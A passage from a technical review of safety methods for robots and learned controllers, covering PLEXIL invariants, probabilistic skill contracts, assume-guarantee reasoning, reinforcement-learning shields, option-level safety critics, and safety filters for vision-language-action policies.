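NASA's Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) has all three kinds of condition. Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues (2006), in *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)*, describe plans as trees of nodes. A node at the bottom issues a command or sets a variable, and a higher node holds a list of other nodes. The executive, the program that runs the plan, checks a node's precondition and postcondition once each, but it monitors the invariant for as long as the node runs, much as the Remote Agent's property locks did. Engineers have used PLEXIL for robots, unmanned vehicles and automated human habitats.

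The project's documentation, PLEXIL (2021), sets out what the executive does when an invariant turns false while a node is running:

1. It records the node's outcome as a failure and the cause as a failed invariant.
2. If the node has issued a command, the executive aborts the command, puts the node into a state called Failing and waits for confirmation of the abort. If the node holds a list, the executive aborts everything below it and records "parent failed" as the cause for each of those nodes.
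3. When the abort is complete, the failed node's current run is over. The node may run again if it has a repeat condition and that condition is true. The nodes below it do not run again by themselves.

The aborted nodes cannot clean up after themselves, so any clean-up has to come from a sibling, a separate node under the same parent. In an example Mars rover plan from Estlin and colleagues, the drive to the second location has an invariant about arriving on time. A sibling node waits for the drive to finish with a failed invariant, then commands the rover to stop. Under the current rules, such a sibling would wait forever if confirmation of the abort never came.

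An abort also comes after the invariant has failed. With the invariant "no full cup is above the keyboard", the arm would receive the abort when the cup was already there, and might simply stop in that position. The engineer should therefore build the stopping distance into the invariant. If the arm can brake at 100 centimetres per second squared, it needs

20² / (2 × 100) = 2 centimetres

to stop, and if the abort takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the cup travels another 2 centimetres first. An invariant that keeps the edge of the cup at least 4 centimetres from the keyboard would trigger in time.

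The executive evaluates conditions using only the values it has looked up. A plan can specify that a sensor value is read at a fixed frequency, or reported whenever it changes by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the invariant requires a battery voltage above 20, the tolerance is 1 volt and the last report was 20.5. A drop to 19.6 is too small to report, so the node keeps running. A value can also be unknown, for instance after a sensor fails. The executive aborts a node when its invariant becomes false, and "unknown" does not count as false, so an engineer who wants a failed sensor to stop the action has to write that into the condition.

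### Dividing a success probability among skills

A learned skill rarely meets its postcondition every time, so its contract needs to include a probability of meeting it. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for composing such skills. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

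Each skill c has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit T and a required probability p_c. To meet its requirement, the skill must satisfy

P(reach an exit state within T steps | start in s) ≥ p_c for every entry state s.

As on the race track, the skills have to fit together. For any two skills, either all of the first skill's exit states must be entry states of the second, or none of them may be.

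A high-level model then treats every skill as one action. With probability p_c the action leads to the next group of states, and otherwise it leads to a failure state. Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its requirement, the real system reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts. For skills in a row, the prediction is the product of their probabilities. Four skills at 0.95 give

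0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

and to reach 0.95 overall, each of the four needs

0.95^(1/4) ≈ 0.987.

Each skill may therefore fail about once in 78 runs instead of once in 20. Multiplying the skills' success probabilities does not require their failures to be independent in general, because each requirement holds from every entry state, however the previous skill reached it.

The method computes the p_c automatically. An optimizer minimizes the total of the required probabilities while keeping some route that reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Skills that are not on the route need no training. After each round of training, the software measures how often the trained skill succeeds and solves the problem again. A skill's new requirement may not be lower than the success rate it has already achieved, and once the skill has used up its training budget, the requirement may not be higher than that rate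 either.

### A route through lava, then around it

In the main experiment, an agent must cross a labyrinth of rooms, some with lava on the floor, and reach the goal with probability 0.95. Each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The shortest route uses four skills and passes the lava. At one point in training, the optimizer set the required success probability at 1.0 for two of these skills and 0.97 for the other two. It no longer used an even split of 0.987 per skill, presumably because two skills were already succeeding in every test, so the others each needed only √0.95 ≈ 0.975.

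One of those two had to cross the upper lava room. Its success probability reached only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps, so no route through that room could reach 0.95. The optimizer switched to a longer route without lava and required 0.99 from each of its five skills, for an overall probability of 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The agent met the overall target after fewer than two million steps in total. A single policy for the whole labyrinth took about thirty million, though Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because their method receives the entry and exit states in advance.

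The result was similar when the agent saw only small images of its surroundings. The skill in the upper lava room reached a success probability of 0.94, the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, and the optimizer again chose the longer route. In a version with a rolling ball and simulated physics, the skills met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million. Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the agent had learned every skill it needed, so the model could predict success before the agent took a step.

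The theorem requires a lower limit that holds from every entry state, but the labyrinth experiment estimated each probability from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states. If a skill always succeeds from nine entry states and succeeds 90% of the time from a tenth, its average success rate is 0.99 but its guaranteed rate is 0.90, and the previous skill might always end in the tenth state. The estimates are also subject to sampling error. A skill that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured rate of 0.99, but its lower limit at 95% confidence is only about 0.974, and five such skills give a bound of about 0.88. Five skills with no failures in 300 runs each would just reach 0.95, but the confidence that all five limits hold at once would be well below 95%.

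### Whether success includes staying safe

In this method, a skill succeeds if it reaches an exit state in time, regardless of the states it passes through on the way. In the labyrinth, runs that touch lava count as failures only because lava ends the run before the agent reaches the exit. If the rule forbade crossing something that doesn't end the run, such as a wet floor, a skill that crossed it every time could still have a success rate of 1.

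Neary and colleagues point out that more complex rules can become goals of this kind if the state also records progress on the rule. For example, if the state has a violation flag, the exit states would include only those where the flag is false. The 0.95 would then cover both violations and late arrivals, as in DiRL.

Ending the run at a violation can also give the agent an incentive to commit one. In the version with the ball, the agent received a penalty at every step, and the penalty grew with its distance from the exit. It could have stopped these penalties by rolling into the lava, so Neary and colleagues added a separate penalty for touching lava.

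### When an assumption breaks halfway

The entry states describe what must be true when a skill starts, but many skills also need something to stay true. The arm may keep the cup level only as long as nobody pushes it. Assume-guarantee reasoning writes this down as a contract (A, G), in which the component guarantees G as long as the assumption A holds. Logically, the contract says

A implies G.

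If somebody pushes the arm, assumption A is false and the guarantee no longer applies, so the coffee can spill without any component breaking its contract. Checking A only at the start would miss a push that comes two seconds later. A has to hold throughout the action, and the system has to monitor it, for example with a force sensor. In PLEXIL, an engineer can make A part of the node's invariant.

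Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend contracts for learned components to record what engineers expect, but warn that a contract is not itself a guarantee. They want a component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, so that other components stop relying on its output.

Assumptions can also go in a circle. Suppose two robots share a corridor. Robot 1 guarantees to stay on its side if robot 2 stays on the other, and robot 2 guarantees the reverse. Each guarantee seems to supply the other's assumption, which suggests that both robots will stay on their sides. But the contracts say only

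G₂ implies G₁, and G₁ implies G₂.

Both statements are true if both robots cross the line, so the contracts do not rule out a collision.

The argument works if each robot's guarantee depends on the other's past behavior. Suppose robot 1 guarantees that it will be on its own side at step t + 1 if robot 2 has been on the other side at every step up to t, and robot 2 makes the same guarantee with the roles swapped. If both start on their own sides, both are still there at step 1, therefore also at step 2, and so on, so neither can be the first to cross without breaking its own contract.

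### ScenicProver: contracts over a whole run

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks contracts against traces, which record the state of the system and its surroundings at every time step of a run. A guarantee such as "always at least two metres from the car in front" therefore applies at each recorded step, including those in the middle of an action. The tool accepts simulated tests, proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and assumptions that the user states explicitly as evidence for a contract. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its contract.

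If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

however their failures are related. For four contracts at 0.95, this gives 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 for Neary and colleagues' skills. The components of a car run at the same time and may fail in different runs, so the tool has to allow for the worst case. It doesn't solve the problem of circular contracts either. A run satisfies the combination of two contracts exactly when it satisfies each of them, and the run in which both robots cross the line does.

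One case study is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the one ahead. Three sensors measure the distance, and the software takes the median of their readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, the median is accurate to within the same error, because it always lies between their two readings. Vin and colleagues prove this in Lean. The proof covers the 35% of situations in which both guarantees apply, so the tool can use all its simulation time on the other 65%.

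| | Emergency brake | Drone in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations needing no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Lower limit after 8 hours, system tested as a whole | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower limit after 8 hours, with contracts | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the brake, testing with contracts gave a better limit in 15 minutes than whole-system testing gave in 8 hours. The drone had to fly along a wall without coming too close to it or the ground. Contracts lowered the highest failure rate that the drone's tests could not rule out, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

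These gains depend on the sensor makers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assume rather than test. If the radar is less accurate than its maker promises, the proof for the 35% no longer applies. They also assume that full braking slows the car as specified with probability at least 99%, which lowers the result for the brake by one percentage point. The limits apply to the simulated car and drone, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

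### Where invariants come from

Engineers usually write invariants by hand, and a mistake in one can be hard to notice. In Estlin and colleagues' rover example, the text says that the rover should abandon a drive if it is going to arrive too late. The invariant in the printed plan is

current time + estimated time to goal > end time,

which is true when the rover is late. Taken literally, it would abort every drive that was on schedule and let the late ones continue. A test with a single late drive would reveal the error, but only if somebody ran it.

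Software can also search for invariants. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for inductive invariants, which meet three conditions:

- the invariant holds at the start;
- if it holds before a step of the system, it holds after the step;
- it implies the safety rule.

"The cup is not above the keyboard" fails the second condition, because a moving cup can satisfy it when it is already too late to brake, like the car that needed 10 metres to stop and had only 9. A stronger condition works. If d is the distance to the keyboard, v the speed towards it and a the braking deceleration, the condition is

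d ≥ v²/2a.

Under full braking, both sides shrink at the same rate, so a controller that brakes as soon as they are equal keeps the condition true.

An inductive invariant for a large system can become very complicated, because every possible step of every component must preserve it. Dardik and Kang therefore give each component a contract and search for a smaller invariant that only that component's steps must preserve. Together, the small invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system. They tried this on two protocols for distributed databases. No existing automatic method could handle one of these, from MongoDB, but they found an invariant for it with some manual help. Unlike a robot arm with a learned controller, such protocols have exact rules for every step.

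Language models can propose invariants too. Zheng and colleagues would let them draft contracts from written requirements, but want separate checks that each draft is consistent, traceable to a requirement and compatible with the system's behavior. Proofs are easier to delegate, because a proof checker can reject a bad one. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the emergency brake by hand, whereas the coding agent Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. The tool used the contracts to generate the statements to prove, so the agent could not make its task easier by proving something else. But a proof checker cannot detect a reversed inequality in the contract itself.

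Quartey trains robot skills to predict both movements and symbolic facts, such as whether the robot is holding an object. A planner can use the predicted facts to track progress and replan when something goes wrong. But these predictions are weak evidence that an invariant holds, because a network that is wrong about where the cup is may also wrongly predict that the keyboard is clear.

### When a learned policy cannot prove its invariant

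Success in training does not prove that a learned policy keeps an invariant, but a verifier can prove it for some policies. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) over-approximate the set of states a drone could be in at each time step under a given network. They accept the network for a subtask only if every set before the last lies inside the allowed region and the last lies inside the exit region. The last set then becomes the starting set for the next network. Like the proofs for the track segments, the method checks an invariant and a postcondition together. It requires linear equations of motion and does not check the motion between time steps.

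Another option is to prove the invariant for a component simpler than the policy. In Vin and colleagues' emergency brake, one component chooses the throttle, and a small filter after it replaces that choice with full braking whenever the measured distance is too short. The Lean proof covers only the filter and assumes nothing about the component that chooses the throttle, so that component could be a neural network without requiring a new proof. The filter still relies on the measured distance. When the radar or the laser is outside its guaranteed conditions, the median may depend on the camera, and if the camera overestimates the distance, the filter can brake too late while still satisfying its contract.

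## Probabilistic Option Shielding: learning whether a whole option is safe

The filter that replaces a risky throttle setting with full braking is a simple shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise try dangerous actions while it learns. A shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it overrides unsafe choices.

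Like the ReachECO repair method, a shield has to keep the agent out of states from which harm is unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a cliff to brake in time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find those states. The software starts with a list of unsafe states and keeps adding any state from which the environment can force the agent into a listed one. Once the list stops growing, an agent in an unlisted state can avoid the listed states forever. This computation needs a model of the environment.

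If some risk is acceptable, the shield can allow every action that still lets the agent keep the probability of harm within a limit. But the total risk can then exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a task with four steps, a safe action A, an action B that fails with probability 0.1, and a limit of 0.1 for the whole task. The shield allows B every time, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows that a shield sometimes has to account for earlier risks when deciding whether to allow an action.

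### Making dangerous actions less likely

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, do without a full model. Their shield needs only rules for judging the next action, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". If the camera software puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The shield then multiplies the probability of each action by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

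π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions that the policy π would choose. If the agent would accelerate half the time and its other actions were perfectly safe, the shield would lower the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22.

Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes the next step less safe. If p is the safety of an action drawn from π, the average safety changes from E[p] to E[p²]/E[p], which is at least E[p] because E[p²] is never smaller than E[p]².

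That guarantee covers only one step. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating is safe at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may have too little distance to stop.

### The safety of a whole option

Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, applies the same reweighting to options, measuring each option's safety as the expected product of its per-step safety probabilities. An option whose three steps have safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.99 has a safety of 0.882, whereas a shield based only on the first step would assign it 0.99.

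The product has a recursive form. Let f(s) be the probability that the rest of the option is safe from state s. After the first action a, the world moves to s′. There the option stops with probability β(s′), in which case nothing more can go wrong during it, or it continues with remaining safety f(s′):

f(s) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) f(s′) ) ].

In the example, the option always stops after its third step. Working backwards gives an f of 0.99 before the third step, 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 before the second and 0.99 × 0.891 ≈ 0.882 before the first. If the option instead had a 50% chance of stopping after its first step, its safety would be 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.891) ≈ 0.936.

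The higher number does not necessarily mean less danger, because anything that happens after an option stops early counts towards the next option. An option that ends at full speed just short of a cliff can have a safety of 1. The method extends the shield's lookahead only from one step to one option, so risk can still build up over several options, as it does with the four Bs. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) adds a risk budget to the state, but its shield works on single actions.

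Because f appears on both sides of the equation, it is well defined only if the equation has a single solution. Ascari and colleagues prove that it does if the option always ends within some fixed number of steps N from any starting state. They take any guess for f with values between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation to it. After k rounds, two guesses can differ by at most their original difference times the highest probability, over all starting states, that the option is still running after k steps. That probability is zero when k = N, so after N rounds every guess has become the same function.

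The assumption matters, for example, when a robot circles forever without touching anything. Every step is perfectly safe and β is always 0, so the equation reduces to f(s) = f(s′), which any constant satisfies, including 0.1 and 1.

### Learning the number from experience

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute the expectation directly. It trains a safety critic, a table or neural network with an estimate f̂ for each state and option. After each step the critic forms a target y and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

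y = P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) f̂(s′) ),

f̂(s) ← f̂(s) + α (y − f̂(s)).

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 for the first state of the example and 0.891 for the second. If the first step has safety 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.891 ≈ 0.882, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for the first state rises from 0.5 to 0.538. These estimates do not depend on how the agent chooses among its options, so the critic can learn from runs under any policy for choosing options, before or during the agent's training. At first the critic may offer no protection, since a table filled with 0.5 leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

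Even with a perfect critic, reweighting options by their safety does not keep the agent safe when every option is dangerous. If the only two options have safety 0.1 and 0.2 and the agent was equally likely to choose either, reweighting changes their probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. The chance of a safe run rises only from 0.15 to about 0.167. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield with a risk threshold that falls back to the least unsafe action when none passes. It would always pick the option with safety 0.2, which is better but still fails four times in five. The agent needs a safer option, such as waiting where it is.

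Reweighting can also fail when the agent strongly prefers a dangerous option. If the agent favours an option with safety 0.1 over a perfectly safe one by 99 to 1, the shield reduces the odds to 9.9 to 1, and the agent still takes the dangerous option about 91% of the time. Training can produce such a preference if the dangerous option yields a high reward. For their one-step shield, Yang and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe.

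### Two maps in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in *LogiCity* (2024), a simulator of simplified city traffic governed by logical rules. The agent must cross a grid of streets and receives a reward only at the goal. Each of its four options takes it to the next intersection in one direction. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route. An episode ends at the first violation.

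The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells and simulates inertia by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move instead of making the one it chose. Each method used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

There were five baselines. Two chose single moves, one without a shield and one with Yang and colleagues' one-step shield. The other three chose options, with no safety mechanism, with a fixed penalty for violations, or with a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight the software adjusts during training to keep violations under a limit. The table shows how many fewer violations option shielding caused during training:

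| Map | Baseline | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian penalty | almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single moves, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

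With either critic, the agent also learned to reach the goal by a near-optimal route. On the Large Map, the three baselines missing from the table had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so only the Stochastic Map allows a comparison with one-step shielding. The fixed penalty failed on the Large Map at every size Ascari and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1.

Even with the online critic's percentage reductions, a fair number of violations remain. The chosen Lagrangian baseline committed 773 violations on average in the tuning runs on the Large Map, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130.

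The results on the Stochastic Map fit the idea that a one-step shield reacts too late. The shield's rules treat stopping as always safe, but if the agent has just moved towards a pedestrian in the next cell and then chooses to stop, inertia carries it into the pedestrian with probability 0.3. An option-level shield can steer the agent away from that road at the intersection before it.

### What the tests leave out

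Ascari and colleagues assume that the options are given, the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free. Each step is then either safe or unsafe, so the product is 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. The critic therefore estimates the probability that the option will end without a violation. The experiments do not test the harder case of uncertain sensors, whose errors tend to cluster.

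The near-zero count for the pretrained critic covers only the training after pretraining. Ascari and colleagues do not report the violations that occurred while the critic was learning, which are harmless in a simulator but would be collisions on a street. The update does not always require a collision, though. If the rules give the next action a safety of 0, the target is 0 whatever state follows, so the agent could record that target and break off before acting. This would work only if the rules detect the danger in time and inertia does not prevent the agent from stopping.

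The shield also acts only when the agent chooses an option. If a pedestrian steps into the road after that, the option continues unless something else interrupts it.

### Variable rewards and unsafe states

An earlier method with a similar aim measures something else. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, train options to maximise

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[δ²],

where Q is the expected return from the initial state s₀ and option o₀, and ψ sets the weight of the penalty. The error δ is the gap between the value that the agent expected and the value it finds one step later, including the reward for that step. The penalty therefore discourages options with unpredictable results.

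They tested it on a four-room grid with a patch of slippery "frozen" cells. Entering an ordinary cell gives a reward of 0, while entering a frozen one gives a random reward between −15 and 15 that also averages 0. Ordinary option-critic took the shortest way to the goal, through the frozen patch, but with the penalty the agent went around it.

The frozen cells count as unsafe in this test only because their rewards vary. A stairwell that deducted exactly 15 points every time would cause no error once the agent had learned to expect the deduction, so the penalty would disappear. A harmless route with occasional, unexpectedly large rewards would still incur the penalty.

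The penalty also applies only to the first state and option of an episode. That was enough on the grid, where episodes started in random cells, but it is poorly suited to a danger that always lies halfway through a run. Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty to every state and option along the path.

In three Atari games, a modest penalty improved the average score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 with ψ = 0.10. Too strong a penalty reduced performance. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 16,881 without the penalty to 298 with ψ = 0.25. These scores measure performance, so a higher score does not establish that the agent visited fewer dangerous states.

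### Predicting where a policy spends its time

A safety critic learns one number about one set of rules. A jumpy world model predicts the states themselves, skipping over the steps in between. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, train such a model on recorded data to predict where a policy spends its time. For a set of states X, the quantity behind the prediction is

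m(X) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₁ in X) + γ P(s₂ in X) + γ² P(s₃ in X) + … ],

where s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states after each step. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares of all states add up to 1. Equivalently, suppose that after each step there is a probability 1 − γ that somebody halts the run. Then m(X) is the probability that the run halts in X. With γ = 0.95 the average run lasts 20 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it lasts 100.

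One model covers many policies and a range of values of γ. To evaluate a sequence of policies, the planner samples a state the robot might reach under the first policy, then samples from that state for the second, and so on. It scores many sequences, starts executing the best one and replans as it goes.

Farebrother and colleagues tested this on simulated mazes and on a robot arm that rearranges cubes. In the largest maze, the best of five policy types reached the goal in 42% of runs alone and 79% with planning. With four cubes, a policy trained by imitation never succeeded alone but succeeded in 76% of runs with planning. On the long tasks, their planner's success rates were on average about three times those of a planner that used single actions and a one-step model.

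### From time in the unsafe set to the chance of entering it

Farebrother and colleagues use these predictions to plan for reward. These predictions could also bound the risk of a violation, although their paper does not derive such a bound. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of inequality to train policies that stay in a safe set up to a chosen time.

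Suppose an option follows a policy for at most N steps, and let q be the probability that it enters the unsafe set U during them. A run that enters U at step j contributes at least (1 − γ)γʲ⁻¹ to the share, even if it leaves at once. Since j is at most N, this is more than (1 − γ)γᴺ. The share m(U) is therefore at least q(1 − γ)γᴺ, which gives

q ≤ m(U) / ((1 − γ)γᴺ).

With γ = 0.95, N = 20 and a share of 0.001, the bound is

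0.001 / (0.05 × 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.056.

With the steps numbered as here, the exponent could be 19 instead of 20, which lowers the bound slightly, to 0.053. The choice of γ matters more, because the same share at γ = 0.99 would give a bound of about 0.12. A planner could compute the bound at several values of γ and keep the lowest.

A share of 0.001 can result from very different risks. The policy might enter U at the first step with probability 0.001 and stay there forever, or enter it at step 20 with probability 0.053 and leave immediately. Farebrother and colleagues note that their reinterpretation of discounting as random halting preserves the time spent in each state but not the statistics of whole runs.

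Adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred would narrow this range. A run that enters U at step j would then count as unsafe from that step on and contribute at least γʲ⁻¹ to the unsafe share. The chance of a violation within 20 steps would be at most about 2.8 times the share computed with the flag, instead of 56 times the share computed without it. The share would usually be larger with the flag, since even a brief visit to U would count for the rest of the run.

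Unlike a safety critic, this method can check a new rule without new training, provided the model's states contain the facts that the rule refers to. The planner counts how many sampled states break the rule. This takes many samples. Even if none of 1,000 samples is unsafe, the share of unsafe states could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence, which gives a bound of 0.17. Supporting a share of 0.001 would take about 3,000 samples with no unsafe state.

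All of this holds only if the model's predictions are accurate, and some of the predicted maze runs pass through walls. Farebrother and colleagues reduced such errors by training the model to make consistent predictions across different values of γ. For one type of policy in the largest maze, this cut the distance between predicted and real states by 28%. Planning success barely changed, because a planner only has to rank its candidates correctly. A safety bound, however, requires the share itself to be accurate. If the true share is 0.003 and the model predicts 0.001, the plans may still be ranked correctly, but the calculated bound on the chance of a violation would be 0.056 when the real chance could be as high as 0.17.

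## Robot policies that commit to a chunk of actions

A shield that acts only when an option starts relies on the option's internal policy to respond to whatever happens next. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. From each observation, a VLA predicts an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the network predicts again, so it responds late to anything that changes in the meantime.

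Robot policies use chunks mainly because these networks are slow. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, at 243 milliseconds per prediction, on a robot that needed a command every 50 milliseconds. One command per prediction would give the robot about four commands a second instead of 20. With eight commands per chunk, each prediction covers 400 milliseconds of motion. Chunks can also make movement more consistent, and Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Switch* that moderately longer chunks improve task success.

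### How far the arm moves on old information

The prediction horizon is the number of commands in a chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot executes before switching to a new chunk. A policy may predict 50 commands and execute only the first 10.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, work with chunks of 50 commands at 50 commands a second. A robot that executes a whole chunk moves for one second without using a new image. If its arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, the hand travels half a metre on old information. If the network computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving, the image is already out of date when that chunk begins. With a computing delay τ, an execution horizon s and f commands per second, the information behind the last command is up to

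τ + s/f

seconds old by the time that command ends.

A chunk is therefore less responsive than an ordinary option. The docking option's policy can steer the robot around a chair that someone pushes into its path, but a chunk has no rule for changing its commands.

### Fewer decisions, but harder ones

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, analyse why such policies produce physically invalid actions. They represent the effect of a chunk by the state where it ends, as the option model does, but they check every state along the way when testing whether the chunk is valid.

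They show that the chance of completing a task of T decisions is at most

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where each p is the highest probability, over all states from which the goal is still reachable, that the policy chooses a valid action that keeps it reachable. Longer chunks mean fewer factors. Suppose a task takes 100 commands and each is right with probability 0.999. The product is about 0.905. With chunks of 20 commands there are only five decisions, but each must succeed with probability 0.98 to give the same result. At 0.97, the product falls to 0.86.

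According to Soh and Lim, each decision gets harder partly because the robot drifts while it executes a chunk without feedback. In tasks such as inserting a peg, every command in the chunk also has to stay within a narrow tolerance.

Longer chunks can also split the valid choices into separate groups. Suppose a bottle stands between the hand and a plate. For the next twentieth of a second, the hand can safely move left, right or straight ahead, but a chunk that covers the whole movement has to go round one side of the bottle. Many VLAs generate a chunk from random noise, and a small change in the noise changes the path only slightly. If some noise values send the hand left and others send it right, some values in between send it into the bottle. Soh and Lim prove that any such policy that uses both sides has a non-zero chance of producing an invalid chunk, however much data it has learned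 from. The policy can avoid this by always passing on the same side, or by first making a discrete choice between left and right.

These effects oppose each other, so some intermediate length should work best. Soh and Lim see this as a reason for the common practice of predicting a long chunk and executing only its beginning.

### Picking a cube off a moving belt

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested π0.5 on tasks with moving objects. The simulated tasks included putting a rolling lemon into a bowl. A real arm had to put a cylinder into a moving cup, grasp a rolling can and pick a red cube off a conveyor belt.

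In simulation, the best prediction horizon was about one second, or 25 commands in one benchmark and 30 in the other. The best execution horizon depended on how long the policy had trained. On the belt, with 20 commands per chunk, a policy trained for 1,000 steps did best when it executed five commands before replanning (71% success), while one trained for 5,000 steps did best with 15 (67%). The second policy barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when it replanned early, its observation had barely changed and it predicted the same slow start. Its successful runs averaged 15.1 seconds when it executed five commands at a time and 8.6 seconds when it executed 15.

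With ten commands at a time, robots that stood still while the network computed succeeded in 20% of trials, and robots that kept moving succeeded in 60% to 75%. But a robot that keeps moving has to join each new chunk to the old one, and if the new chunk starts somewhere else, the arm jumps. The most successful method, ABPolicy, represents motion as a smooth curve and fits the start of each new curve to the recent movement. RTC takes about 0.33 seconds to deliver its first command, but it matches each new chunk to the commands already under way. FASTER takes only about 0.1 seconds but did no better than RTC on the belt. Frequent replanning gives the robot newer information but adds more joins, so it helps only if the joins are smooth.

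Sending the commands faster had the largest effect. On the fast belt (5 centimetres per second), raising the rate from 20 to 30 commands a second increased ABPolicy's successes from 2 of 15 trials (13%) to 14 (93%). The benefit for avoiding obstacles is less clear. The same chunk takes a third less time, but the arm moves 1.5 times as fast, so it covers the same distance while acting on old information and would hit anything in its way with 2.25 times the kinetic energy. Li and colleagues measured task success and timing but did not count collisions.

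### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can correct a policy's commands before they reach the motors. Two recent filters for VLAs use a control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot hand, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. The filter requires

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ) h(xₜ), with κ between 0 and 1,

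and chooses the command closest to the policy's own that meets this condition. If κ is 0.2 and the hand is 10 centimetres outside the margin, it must be at least 8 centimetres outside after the next step and 6.4 after the one after that. The hand can keep approaching, but ever more slowly, so h never becomes negative.

This works only if every step has an available command that meets the condition. The condition covers only the sampled steps, so the margin must allow for motion between them, as in the racing-car proofs.

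### Correcting the whole chunk at once

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks and, separately, a filter for real robots. When the policy issues a chunk, the filter predicts the states that the whole chunk would produce and searches for the most similar chunk that meets the barrier condition at every step. It also penalises abrupt changes between commands, because correcting commands one at a time can make the arm jitter.

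The condition is soft, so the software can violate it by an amount ξ but incurs a penalty. If the hand is 1 centimetre outside the margin and κ is 0.2, the next value of h should be at least 0.8, but with ξ = 3 it can be as low as −2.2, which puts the hand 2.2 centimetres inside the margin. A high penalty makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Cui and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The policy was π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Without the filter, the arm knocked the bottle over, and with the filter, it went around the bottle. They give no success or collision rates for the filter, and they tested it only with a stationary obstacle.

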